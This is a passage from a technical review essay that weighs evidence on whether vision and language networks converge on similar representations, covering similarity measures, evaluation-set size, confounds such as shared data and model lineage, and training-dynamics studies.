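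Pythia provided the only confirmatory test. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibration would lower its trend by at least 0.10, but the trend fell by only about 0.03. This counts against a general rule that calibration removes the trend, but not against their explanation. Pythia's highest score rose by 0.024 with each doubling in size, while the threshold rose by only 0.006, so under their explanation, most of the trend should remain after calibration.

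With only three sizes, the trends for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA can't be statistically significant. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so a perfect ranking has a one-in-six chance of occurring by luck.

The two groups' results also differ, and neither group has explained why. When Shi and colleagues pooled 187 model pairs from BLOOMZ, LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, the correlation between linear CKA and performance rank fell only from 0.50 to 0.40, whereas Gröger and colleagues found a drop from 0.86 to 0.45. One difference between the studies is that the pooled set lacks the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion connection weights.

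The results for debiased CKA are harder to reconcile. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration lowered its correlation with performance from 0.65 to −0.01, while Shi and colleagues found almost no change (0.37 to 0.36). Shuffled scores for debiased CKA on 1,024 inputs have a standard deviation of 0.0014, so calibration should normally subtract only a few thousandths from each score and change the correlation little. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the fall to −0.01 is weak evidence that the trend in overall arrangement came from chance.

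Neighbour overlap remains after calibration, but its trend depends on other choices, such as whether to cut off extreme values as Huh and colleagues did. After subtracting the average shuffled score, Shi and colleagues found that the trend in neighbour overlap at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models was 0.84 with the cutoff and −0.92 without it. The trend in CKA also changed sign, from 0.70 to −1.00.

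## What exactly agrees, and at what level of detail?

Of the evidence for convergence, a rise in neighbour overlap best withstands correction for chance. But the theory behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts much stronger agreement, with a vision network and a language network agreeing on the distance between every pair of inputs. One step in the derivation of that prediction indicates where real networks are likely to disagree.

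### From co-occurrence to a shared table of distances

Huh and colleagues start from the idealised world described earlier, in which events produce pictures and captions. For pictures, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Let P(a, b) be the probability that pictures a and b show events close together in time. Pairs drawn with this probability are positive, and pairs drawn independently are negative.
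2. A network learns to tell positive pairs from negative ones, using only the inner product of the two pictures' vectors.
3. If a share p of the training pairs are positive, the best possible inner product is the logarithm of the odds that a pair is positive:

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{p\,P(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)}=\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)+\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

4. The last term is the same for every pair, so the network's table of inner products is the table of PMI values plus a constant. Not every table of numbers can come from real vectors, but Huh and colleagues prove that some constant makes this one possible if each picture recurs near itself often enough.

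The same steps work for captions, but connecting the two tables requires the one-to-one assumption, under which two pictures, or two captions, co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them. Both tables then equal the events' PMI table, apart from the constants. The constants cancel when one computes distances, so every distance is the same in both networks.

Suppose instead that a dog on a beach and a dog in a kitchen each make up 25% of events, and the open sea makes up the other 50%. The beach dog and the sea occur close together with probability 0.20, and the kitchen dog and the sea with probability 0.05. Chance would give 0.125 for each, so the PMI values are log 1.6 and log 0.4. If the caption for both dogs is "a dog", that caption has a probability of 0.5 and occurs near "the sea" with probability 0.25, as chance predicts, so their PMI is 0. The vision network learns that one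 dog occurs near the sea more often than chance and the other less often, while the language network has a single vector for both dogs, and more training on the same captions would not separate them.

The derivation also covers only this kind of training, called *contrastive*. Most language models learn to predict the next word instead. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that these models pick up co-occurrence too, but it doesn't prove that they reach the same table.

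Even two contrastive methods can lead to different distances. Shi and colleagues analysed an idealised case in which two networks learn from the same kind of data with different contrastive objectives. With enough data, the networks agree on which of any two distances is larger, but a squared distance D in one network becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a setting of the first objective. This formula compresses long distances more than short ones. Computed solutions confirmed the result in this idealised case. However, among real networks trained on small images, none of 64 pairs trained with the two objectives met the researchers' criterion for agreeing even on which images are neighbours.

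### A larger evaluation set is a stricter test

In the usual experiment, each input's ten nearest neighbours come from a set of only 1,024 inputs. If the set contains no other car, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a red sports car may be a lorry. Two networks can easily share that neighbour even if they represent the similarities among cars differently.

Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger sets. They compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters. With 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of images and captions from the web, neighbour overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Most of the remaining matches in the larger sets were near-duplicates that a filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

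An overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for a set that large, whereas 0.135 is about 14 times the chance level for 1,024 pairs. So the two networks are clearly related even at this level of detail. But identical representations would give an overlap of 1 in a set of any size, so two networks can overlap far more than chance and still disagree about almost every neighbour.

When k grew with the set to always include the closest 1% of inputs (10 out of about 1,000, or 10,000 out of a million), overlap hardly changed. The networks therefore agree about as well as before on which inputs are broadly similar.

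Overlap fell much less for same-modality pairs. On Wikipedia sets of up to a million items, overlap at k = 1 stayed at 0.59–0.62 between two sizes of OpenLLaMA and at 0.35–0.45 between two sizes of DINOv2. The models in each pair are closely related, so their overlap is probably too high a standard for image–text pairs. Koepke and colleagues also compared DINOv2 with CLIP's image model, which was trained differently, and found lower but still fairly stable overlap. No same-modality pair lost more than half its overlap, while image–text overlap fell by a factor of about 50.

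They checked several other explanations. Overlap still fell as the sets grew when they chose the best layers separately for each set size, used larger models or models from other families, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words. Overlap between video and text models, and between audio and text models, also fell in sets of up to 100,000.

Shi and colleagues reply that comparing a fixed number k of nearest neighbours tests agreement over shorter distances as the set grows. Suppose two networks place inputs along a line 1,000 units long and disagree about each input's position by around 5 units. With 20 inputs, the typical gap is 50 units, so the disagreement rarely changes an input's nearest neighbour. With 2,000 inputs, the typical gap is half a unit, and the nearest neighbours almost never match. The networks still disagree by around 5 units, but the larger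 set requires them to agree over a much shorter distance.

Their own measurements used nested sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with short captions. With k fixed at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The fitted slopes correspond to these changes each time the set doubles:

| Pair | Change in neighbour overlap per doubling |
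|---|---|
| Two Pythia language models with different random seeds | −1% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −33% |
| Unrelated representations | −50% |

Neighbour-overlap scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4% when k was the same fraction of the evaluation set. One can therefore compare scores across sets of different sizes if k is the same fraction of each set.

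The two groups disagree less than it seems, since both hold that keeping k fixed in a larger set makes the test finer. Shi and colleagues are right that a drop from 0.135 to 0.008 doesn't mean the representations got worse. But a finer test doesn't have to lower the score, as the Pythia pairs show. The steep fall for image–text pairs means that the image and text representations differ in which inputs are closest, even though they are similar in which inputs are fairly close.

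Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, which they measured using the 10 nearest neighbours out of 1,024, or about the closest 1%. Koepke and colleagues call neighbourhoods of that size coarse.

The same limit applies to the claim that better language models overlap more with vision models. In a set of a million items, Koepke and colleagues found that better language models no longer had clearly higher overlap with DINOv2 at k = 10, although the trend returned at k = 10,000. The missing trend at k = 10 is by itself weak evidence against convergence in fine detail. If overlap is around 0.01, 1,024 queries with ten neighbours each yield only about 100 matches in total, too few to reveal a modest difference between models. Still, the result means that the published trend is evidence only of convergence in broad groupings.

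### When a picture has many captions

The standard test pairs each picture with exactly one caption, as the derivation does. To relax this, Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. They added the extra captions or images one at a time while keeping the other side fixed. Neighbour overlap fell at k = 1, k = 10 and even k = n/100.

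The measure itself causes most of this fall. Suppose each caption has 12 pictures and k is 10. A picture's ten nearest neighbours may all be other pictures of the same caption, while the caption's ten nearest neighbours must be other captions. The lists then don't match, even if the two networks arrange the scenes in exactly the same way.

Koepke and colleagues tried a version of neighbour overlap that fixes a radius around each query instead of a number of neighbours, and that treats all pictures of one caption as the same item. Similarity then stayed stable as they added pictures or captions. So broad agreement persists without one-to-one pairing, at least in this dataset, but ordinary neighbour overlap can't detect this. An evaluation set with a varying number of captions per picture would need a similar correction.

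### How close is close? Same-modality ceilings

An overlap of 0.16 is hard to interpret without knowing what two good models of the same kind would score. Herbst and colleagues compared four kinds of model pair: untrained networks, separately trained vision and language models, models trained jointly on images and text, and two models of the same modality. They used 1,024 image–caption pairs and k = 10 for every comparison.

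On COCO and DOCCI, DINO vision models paired with text-embedding models had overlaps above 0.3. This was higher than the overlap between the image and text encoders of CLIP or SigLIP 2, even though those models learned from captioned images. A newer jointly trained model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, scored higher still. Same-modality pairs reached about 0.5.

Beating CLIP on neighbour overlap is less impressive than it sounds. CLIP is trained to place a picture closer to its own caption than to other captions, and its training never directly compares one picture with another. Neighbour overlap depends entirely on comparing pictures with pictures and captions with captions. The same-modality ceiling is the better comparison, and separately trained vision and language models reach a little over half of it on good captions.

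Koepke and colleagues made a more detailed comparison on ImageNet, whose labels make it possible to separate agreement between categories from agreement within them. They wrote a new caption for every picture with Google's Gemini model and compared DINOv2 with 12 language models. The table gives the image–text score as a share of the score for two vision models:

| What they compared | Share of the vision ceiling |
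|---|---|
| CKA over all images | 83–92% |
| RSA over all images | 51–58% |
| RSA over category averages | about 84% |
| RSA within each category | 77–85% |

The first two rows differ because CKA depends heavily on the largest principal components. To locate the disagreement, Koepke and colleagues rebuilt each representation from those components alone. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was highest, at 0.75, with three components and fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. Those three components accounted for less than a third of the variance in either network but 80% of the weight in CKA.

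Restoring the other components lowered RSA by at most 0.02 between two vision models or between two language models, so those components aren't simply noise. Each modality has a consistent finer arrangement, which differs between vision and language.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but order the details within categories differently. The first claim is well supported, but the second fits poorly with the last row of the table, where agreement within categories is about as good, relative to the ceiling, as agreement between category averages. With a thousand equally sized categories, only about one pair of images in a thousand comes from the same category, so the low score over all images must come mainly from pairs in different categories. Perhaps the two networks agree on how dogs relate to boats in general, but not on how one particular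 dog relates to one particular boat. Averaging over each category would hide this disagreement.

Longer captions raised the image–text scores, but only up to around 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues take this to mean that the remaining gap comes from how the networks organise information, not from missing information. That is plausible, but Gemini's longer captions may describe the same salient objects in more words and still leave out textures or exact positions that matter to DINOv2. The language models agreed closely with one another at every caption length, which shows that they process the captions consistently, but not that the captions contain everything in the pictures.

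The vision ceiling also depends on the choice of models. RSA was about 0.95 between vision models from the same family but only 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3, which Koepke and colleagues count as different families even though DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2. Less closely related vision models might agree less, which would make the gap between images and text look smaller.

### Which layers and how many dimensions?

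Herbst and colleagues compared every layer of the vision model DINOv3 with every layer of the language model Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia captions, rather than reporting only the best match. Similarity was concentrated in the later layers and peaked at 0.143, between layer 21 of the vision model and layer 30 of the language model. The final layers never gave the best match and were sometimes far from it. This makes sense for a language model, whose last layers have to predict the next word.

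Similarity between models of the same modality was less confined to particular layers than similarity between language and vision models. Overlap between Qwen3-8B and the text-embedding model NV-Embed-v2 was around 0.5 across many pairs of early and middle layers. So these two models already arrange captions in similar ways in layers much earlier than those that best match a vision model.

They then compressed each layer with principal components and measured neighbour overlap again. Keeping enough components to explain 40% of the variance left the overlap unchanged or slightly higher for most models. About 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions captured most of the overlap. With much stronger compression, the overlap collapsed.

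This result is compatible with the finding that agreement peaks at three components, because the two studies used different measures. Three directions are enough to get the broad layout of ImageNet's categories roughly right, which is most of what RSA measures. Picking out the ten nearest captions among 1,024 requires finer distinctions, and therefore more directions. The two modalities therefore share more than a handful of large categories, though the shared structure still occupies a small part of either space.

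### Do networks agree on anything global?

Gröger et al. compared a local measure that ignores exact distances (neighbour overlap) with global measures that use them (such as CKA). You et al. point out that these measures differ in two ways, so the global ones might lose their trend either because they are global or because they depend on exact distances.

Tree overlap is a global measure of agreement between two networks that ignores exact distances. It compares their *minimum spanning trees*. A network's minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. One can build it by going through all possible links from shortest to longest and keeping each link that joins two groups not yet connected. The tree always has n − 1 links, and tree overlap is the share of these links that the two networks have in common.

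For inputs at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line, nearest-neighbour links join 0 to 1 and 5 to 6, leaving two separate pairs. The tree has those two links and must also link 1 to 5, across the gap. This is why You and colleagues call the tree global, although they acknowledge that individual links can be short.

They also made a stricter version of each measure, in which a shared link counts for less if its length differs between the networks. After rescaling the distances in each network, a link with lengths d_X and d_Y counts as

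$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where a smaller τ is stricter. This gives four measures in all, two local and two global, with one of each kind ignoring distances.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, neighbour overlap and tree overlap behaved almost identically. Both generally rose with model size, even after calibration, and the rank correlation between them was 0.968. Requiring the lengths to match reduced the scores at both scales:

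| τ | Weight of a link that is 10% longer in one network | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The trend with model size also flattened as τ became smaller. The same happened with 143 pairs of video and text models, and with another distance measure. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, at both local and global scales, but much less on the distances between them.

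The drop to 6% sounds worse than it is, because the strictest settings mainly penalise the same mismatch more heavily. The distances to shared neighbours seem to differ by roughly 17% on average. If their log lengths differed by 0.16 on average (about 17%), and the differences followed an exponential distribution, with small ones more common than large ones, shared neighbours would retain 86%, 38% and 6%, all close to the real figures. Whether 17% is a lot depends on how much neighbours' distances vary. A comparison with two vision models would help judge this, but all of these pairs cross modalities.

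The flattening of the trend is more informative, because You and colleagues measured it with rank correlations, which don't shrink just because all the scores do. But a very strict score is noisy, because it depends on the few links whose lengths match almost exactly, and noise alone can weaken a rank correlation.

### How much of the tree is just neighbours?

Shi and colleagues question whether tree overlap is a global measure. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree's links. For the 136 pairs of vision and language models they tested, 88% of the links shared by the two trees were nearest-neighbour links. Tree overlap was only 1.2 to 1.3 times the nearest-neighbour overlap, which would explain why You and colleagues found the two so closely correlated.

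Nearest-neighbour links made up 84% to 85% of each tree, so they would make up about the same share of the shared links, rather than 88%, if the networks agreed equally well on all kinds of link. By a rough calculation from these medians, the two networks were about three-quarters as likely to share one of the other links, which Shi and colleagues call *bridges*, as to share a nearest-neighbour link. In at least 93% of pairs, the networks shared more bridges than expected by chance. Bridge overlap showed no reliable trend with model size (for the BLOOMZ family, the trend at the last layer was 0.57, with an adjusted p-value of 0.23).

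Vision and language models therefore agree somewhat on how groups of inputs connect. But this agreement has not been shown to increase as the models grow, since greater agreement on nearest neighbours alone could explain the rise in tree overlap.

### Putting the criteria in order

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the dispute comes from treating different criteria as rival answers to one question. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets the first must also meet the second. In this example, network A places four inputs, a, b, c and d, at 0, 1, 5 and 6.5 on a line. The table compares it with four versions of network B:

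| Network B | Positions of a, b, c, d | Same nearest neighbours? | Same tree? | Same order of all distances? | Same distances, up to scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything doubled | 0, 2, 10, 13 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gap stretched | 0, 1, 101, 102.5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| c and d swapped | 0, 1, 6.5, 5 | yes | no | no | no |
| b moved next to c | 0, 3, 4, 6.5 | no | yes | no | no |

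If two networks have the same distances up to scale, they must have the same order of distances. If they have the same order, they must have the same neighbours and the same tree. The reverse doesn't hold, so neighbour overlap and tree overlap are both weaker than agreement on the order of distances. They can't be ranked against each other because, as the last two rows show, neither implies the other.

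Measured representations never match perfectly, so each criterion also needs a tolerance. For example, linear CKA between network A and the version with the stretched gap is still 0.95.

Huh and colleagues make a claim at the strong end of this ordering, but their main evidence is near the weak end and would look the same if only a weaker claim were true.

Vision and language models order distances differently, so a simple stretch of one model's distances relative to the other's doesn't explain the weak CKA results. The second row suggests that explanation, under which the models would still agree on the order of all distances. Shi and colleagues tested it by looking for an increasing curve that would turn one network's squared distances into the other's. At the median, the best curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight line did.

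### Shared attributes with different weights

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why networks might agree on broad neighbourhoods but not on distances. They start from the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network's vector for an input is roughly a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input. In their model, the vector for an input X is

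$$f(X)=A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big)+\eta$$

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes X has. It depends only on the input, so it is the same for every network. M(X) lists the weight a particular network gives each attribute, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the two lists. The columns of A are the network's directions for the attributes, and η is noise.

For example, suppose each picture has one object and one setting. A vision network gives the object a weight of 0.6 and the setting 0.8, while a language network does the reverse, and all the directions are perpendicular. These are the inner products with a picture of a dog on a beach:

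| Other picture | Vision network | Language network |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a beach | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Dog in a kitchen | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Cat in a garden | 0 | 0 |

Both networks place the cat farthest from the dog on the beach because the two pictures share no attribute, but they disagree about which picture is nearest. In a small evaluation set, most pictures are like the cat in sharing no attribute with the dog on the beach, so the networks look fairly similar. As the set grows to include more pictures that share some attributes, the different weights matter more and neighbour overlap falls.

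Bangachev and colleagues prove a general version of this. If noise is low and the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular, inputs that share enough attributes are close together in every such network, and inputs that are close together must share some attributes. Networks can differ on pairs of inputs whose overlap falls between these two thresholds, and this range widens with noise and with differences in the weights. The researchers present the result as an explanation of shared local neighbourhoods, but the guarantee covers only broad neighbourhoods, because it doesn't determine how a network ranks inputs that share similar numbers of attributes.

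Their evidence comes partly from *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite each vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large set. The resulting features often matched better between image and text models than the original vectors did. Subtracting each network's average vector and rescaling also consistently raised similarity. In a separate test on English words, language models and text-embedding models agreed more about the neighbours of common words than of rare ones. The disagreement shrank roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, as expected if it came from too few training examples. But rare words differ from common ones in other ways. For example, models often split rare words into several tokens, which could affect how consistently the models represent them.

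## Could shared data, lineage or training explain the link with performance?

Most of the published trends come from comparing public models that different teams built for their own purposes. The better-scoring models are usually larger, newer and trained on more data, and any of these differences could make their representations more similar even if capability itself had no effect.

Shared data is the most obvious possible explanation. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists five families of language models (GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi) that were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. If the developers of better models collect more of the web, those models will also share more training text.

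Some models are also derived from others. Developers often train an existing model further, or use *distillation*, in which a new model learns to imitate an older one. The smaller DINOv2 models, for example, learned by imitating the largest, so a match between them is weak evidence that separate training produces similar representations. Lineage and data also have visible effects in other models. Language models from the same developer share more mistakes than those from different developers, and on familiar materials, scientific models tend to group by training data.

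### Fifteen models, three observations

Suppose a researcher compares 15 language models with one vision model. The language models come from three families, and all the models in a family are equally similar to the vision model:

| Family | Benchmark scores | Similarity to the vision model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36, 38, 40, 42, 44 | 0.10 |
| B | 56, 58, 60, 62, 64 | 0.14 |
| C | 76, 78, 80, 82, 84 | 0.18 |

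Across all 15 models, the correlation between score and similarity is 0.985. A standard significance test, which treats the models as independent, gives a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion. But within each family, models with higher scores don't have higher similarity. There are in effect only three observations, one per family, and if score and similarity were unrelated, the three families would still fall into this order one time in six. The difference between families could also have another cause, such as family C having been trained on more picture captions than family A.

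Real studies can come fairly close to this. The 204 model pairs in Gröger and colleagues' reanalysis include only 12 language models, from three families (BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1). However, the fixed-layer trends that Shi and colleagues found, described earlier, hold within each family, so differences between families can't explain them. These trends are with model size rather than capability, and Shi and colleagues note that depth and width increase along with size in the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families.

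### What statistical corrections can do

The simplest correction is to estimate the slope *within families*, by subtracting each family's average score and average similarity before fitting a line. In the example, the slope drops to zero. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that all members of a family share, such as a developer or a common dataset. It can't remove the effect of anything that changes with the score within a family, such as network width. Scores within a family also cover a narrow range, so noise can hide a real slope.

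*Family-level resampling* keeps the pooled slope but is meant to estimate its uncertainty accurately. The analyst draws whole families at random, with replacement, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this many times. With three families, there are 27 equally likely draws. Three of them contain only one family, so similarity doesn't vary, but the other 24 all give a correlation above 0.95. Resampling therefore makes the trend look secure even with only three families. The method needs many families to work, and few studies have enough.

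A *mixed-effects model* gives each family its own baseline, which it treats as a random draw. The usual version assumes that a family's baseline has nothing to do with its average score, and the example violates this completely. A better version estimates two slopes:

$$s_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_W\,(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)+\beta_B\,\bar x_j+u_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here s_ij is the similarity between model i in family j and the vision model, x_ij is model i's score, x̄_j is the family's average score, u_j is the family's remaining deviation and ε_ij is noise. In the example, the within-family slope β_W is 0, and the between-family slope β_B is 0.002 per point. The regression separates differences within families from differences between them, but it doesn't show why families with higher scores are more similar to the vision model. When the data consist of pairs, the regression also needs a term for each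 model, because one unusual model affects every pair it belongs to.

*Partial correlation* asks whether similarity s and performance p are still related once one allows for a third variable z, such as the logarithm of model size:

$$r_{sp\cdot z}=\frac{r_{sp}-r_{sz}\,r_{pz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sz}^2)(1-r_{pz}^2)}}$$

Suppose similarity correlates at 0.80 with performance and 0.85 with size. The partial correlation between similarity and performance, controlling for size, is then only 0.15 if performance and size correlate at 0.90, but 0.28 if they correlate at 0.85. When performance and size are this closely correlated, small measurement errors can change the partial correlation a lot.

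These methods can adjust only for what researchers know, and developers often don't publish their models' exact training data. If two causes always vary together among the available models, statistics also can't separate them, but researchers can by training new networks.

### Varying the data and the task

Li, Vu and colleagues trained pairs of networks on datasets of equal size and varied the share of training examples the two datasets had in common, from none to all. They did this with small image classifiers, image-reconstructing networks and small language models, using several random seeds for each setting. More overlap generally led to higher CKA, even on test data unlike the training data. The image-reconstructing networks were a partial exception.

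This probably understates the effect of shared data, because even the pairs with no examples in common were trained on samples of the same collection. Two halves of Wikipedia would similarly share topics and style without sharing an article.

To vary only the task, Li and colleagues gave every network the same images, each containing a coloured digit and a geometric shape, but changed the labels. When the tasks overlapped least, one network named the shape and the other named the digit. When they overlapped most, both named the shape, digit and colour. CKA rose with the overlap, which supports Huh and colleagues' proposal that shared tasks produce shared representations. However, the tasks also got harder, with the number of categories rising from 8 or 10 to 800, so difficulty could explain some of the rise in CKA. Training both networks to name only the shape would separate the two explanations.

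An earlier study, *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020), supports the same conclusion. It found that networks trained on the same task had clearly more similar representations under RSA. The RSA score depended mostly on the feature the networks had learned to report, even when another feature of the images was fairly strongly correlated with it.

Li, Vu and colleagues found that shared data and shared tasks can each raise similarity. But they compared only small networks with the same architecture, and their main results rely on CKA, so their findings can't show how much either factor contributes to the trend among large public models.

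### Training objective, image type and size

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues compared 64 public vision models on 23 image datasets in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024). For each dataset, they computed linear CKA for every pair of models, then checked whether pairs that were similar on one dataset were also similar on another. The average correlation between datasets was 0.76. The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or size did. Similarity was most consistent among models trained without labels or captions, and least consistent when one model in the pair was trained with labels and the other with captions.

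The word "drives" in the title is too strong, because the models differ in more than their objective. Only models trained with captions used the very largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection, was trained with labels. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. Nobody can fully separate the effects of objective and data using public models alone.

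They also compared each pair's similarity with the difference in accuracy between the two models. On datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers, accurate models were nearly always similar. On ImageNet, many pairs did well despite low CKA. The link between performance and similarity therefore depends on the test images, even for the same set of models.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, separated the possible causes by training variants of DINOv3 from scratch, varying size, amount of training and type of image independently. They then tested how well a linear map from each model's vectors could predict brain activity in people who looked at the same photographs as the model. Brains are a useful comparison because they don't share the models' training data.

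All three factors mattered. To test image type, the researchers trained three networks of the same design on 10 million images each: ordinary photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. The highest brain scores came from large models trained on many ordinary photographs, which mostly show what people see. The effect of size was consistent but small:

| Version of DINOv3 | Connection weights | Average correlation with brain activity |
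|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A fiftyfold increase in size raised the score by 0.011. In a separate analysis of a version with 7 billion weights, training raised the average from 0.03 to 0.09. The two sets of averages don't seem directly comparable, since comparing them would put the biggest model below the smallest, but training clearly had a much larger effect than size.

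Even the small effect of size could arise because larger models have wider layers, which give a linear map more numbers to work with. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies of brains and language models, including one by Lin and colleagues that tested this explanation. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and architecture, and counted only what training added to the score. The advantage of larger models then shrank or even reversed. However, another study in the review found that wider layers could lower the score when performance didn't also improve.

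The same review contains an example of confounding by model size. A study of 25 models found that training language models to follow instructions improved their match with brain activity by 6% on average. Another study found no significant benefit after controlling for size.

### When each network sees something different

Capability and similarity can also come apart because of what the inputs have in common. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, built artificial data in which they controlled this exactly. Each example has two inputs, made from a shared set of features and two private sets:

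$$x_1=[x_r,\,x_{u_1}],\qquad x_2=\phi\big([x_r,\,x_{u_2}]\big)$$

The two inputs share the features x_r, while the private features x_{u₁} and x_{u₂} each appear in only one input. The function φ scrambles the second input without losing information, to imitate the difference between, say, pixels and words. The label depends on a fixed number of features, U of which are private. One network learns to predict the label from x₁. Networks of one to ten layers separately learn to predict it from x₂.

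When U was low, more accurate networks were also more similar. As U rose, the highest similarity between any pair fell. The typical correlation between similarity and accuracy also dropped towards zero, and in some runs it was negative. Deeper networks were still more accurate at every level of U, so they gained capability without reliably becoming more similar.

This is strong evidence against a general rule that capability produces similarity, but weaker evidence against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The hypothesis already allows for a limit set by shared information, and it concerns networks that learn many tasks, whereas each of these networks learned just one.

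Tjandrasuwita and colleagues then tried real data from MultiBench, a collection of tasks that combine video, sound and text. They trained transformers of different depths on each kind of input and correlated their performance with their similarity to models of another kind:

| Dataset | Task | Range of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| MOSEI | emotion in videos | −0.37 to −0.15 |
| MOSI | sentiment in videos | −0.37 to 0.29 |
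| URFUNNY | humour in videos | −0.38 to 0.35 |
| MUStARD | sarcasm in television shows | 0.01 to 0.53 |
| AV-MNIST | digits, written and spoken | 0.94 to 0.97 |

They attribute the weak correlations to private information, such as a tone of voice that the transcript doesn't convey. That fits the artificial data, but other explanations are possible. For instance, if extra depth hardly improved performance on sarcasm or humour, there would be little variation in performance for similarity to correlate with.

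They also repeated the comparison of DINOv2 with language models on Wikipedia captions after deleting some characters and replacing some pixels with noise. With 5% damage, similarity still correlated strongly with language-modelling performance. At 25% and 45%, the correlation disappeared. This result is harder to interpret, since damage removes shared information without adding private information. The damage also changed which language models performed best, with small BLOOM models overtaking all the others.

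### Forcing networks to be similar

If similarity itself improved performance, making networks more similar should make them better. Fang, Zhang and Chan (2025), in *To Align or Not to Align*, tested this with the same kind of artificial data. They trained a network on each input and added a second term to the usual training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{align}}$$

The new term rewards the two networks for giving matching inputs similar vectors and non-matching inputs different ones. At λ = 0, each network learns only its own task, and larger values push the two closer together. Measured similarity rose with λ at every level of shared information, but accuracy didn't:

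| Label-relevant features that are shared | Accuracy as λ rises from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | falls steadily |
| 4 | rises until λ is about 0.4 to 0.6, then falls |
| 6 or 8 | rises, then levels off |

So more similarity can go with worse performance. Part of the harm may come from the networks' small size, since each had only 12 hidden units, which left little room for private features alongside the shared ones. The improvements don't establish that similarity itself helps, because the added term also gives each network information about the other's input, and this extra training signal could raise accuracy even if similarity had no benefit.

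The Platonic Representation Hypothesis says that networks become similar because they become capable. The experiment also tests the reverse, whether making networks similar makes them more capable. A fall in accuracy under forced similarity doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it does mean that similarity alone can't be used as a sign of capability.

Fang and colleagues also found mixed results on MultiBench. On MUStARD, forcing similarity between video and sound raised the video network's accuracy from 54% to 62% and the sound network's from 58% to 66%. On AV-MNIST, the sound network improved slightly, but the image network got slightly worse before partly recovering.

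Fang and colleagues estimate that in AV-MNIST, 0.97 units of the information about the digit are only in the image and just 0.17 are in both the image and the sound. This also casts doubt on Tjandrasuwita and colleagues' explanation for the dataset's very high correlations between similarity and performance, which is that the images and sounds contain largely the same information. If the estimate is right, similarity can correlate strongly with performance even when most of the useful information is in only one modality.

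### Similarity during training

Following networks through training avoids many of the problems with comparing public models, because size, architecture and data stay the same while performance improves. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) trained image networks from different random seeds and compared them after each *epoch*, or full pass through the training data. Most of the networks' final similarity had appeared by the end of the first epoch, well before accuracy peaked. This was true of networks trained with and without labels, and of convolutional networks and vision transformers.

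Small Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed showed a similar pattern. The similarity between their representations peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens of text and then levelled off or fell slightly, while the models kept getting better at predicting the next token up to 300 billion tokens.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared inputs and architecture, rather than the final solution to the task, drive most of the similarity. Late training supports this, since performance improved a lot with no gain in similarity. The evidence from early training is less clear, because one epoch of ImageNet is over a million photographs, enough for a network to learn a good deal about the task. Overall, training raised average similarity in the deeper half of the image networks to about six times its untrained level. Kapoor and colleagues don't establish when within the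 first epoch the rise occurred, and they accept that their measures could miss later changes.

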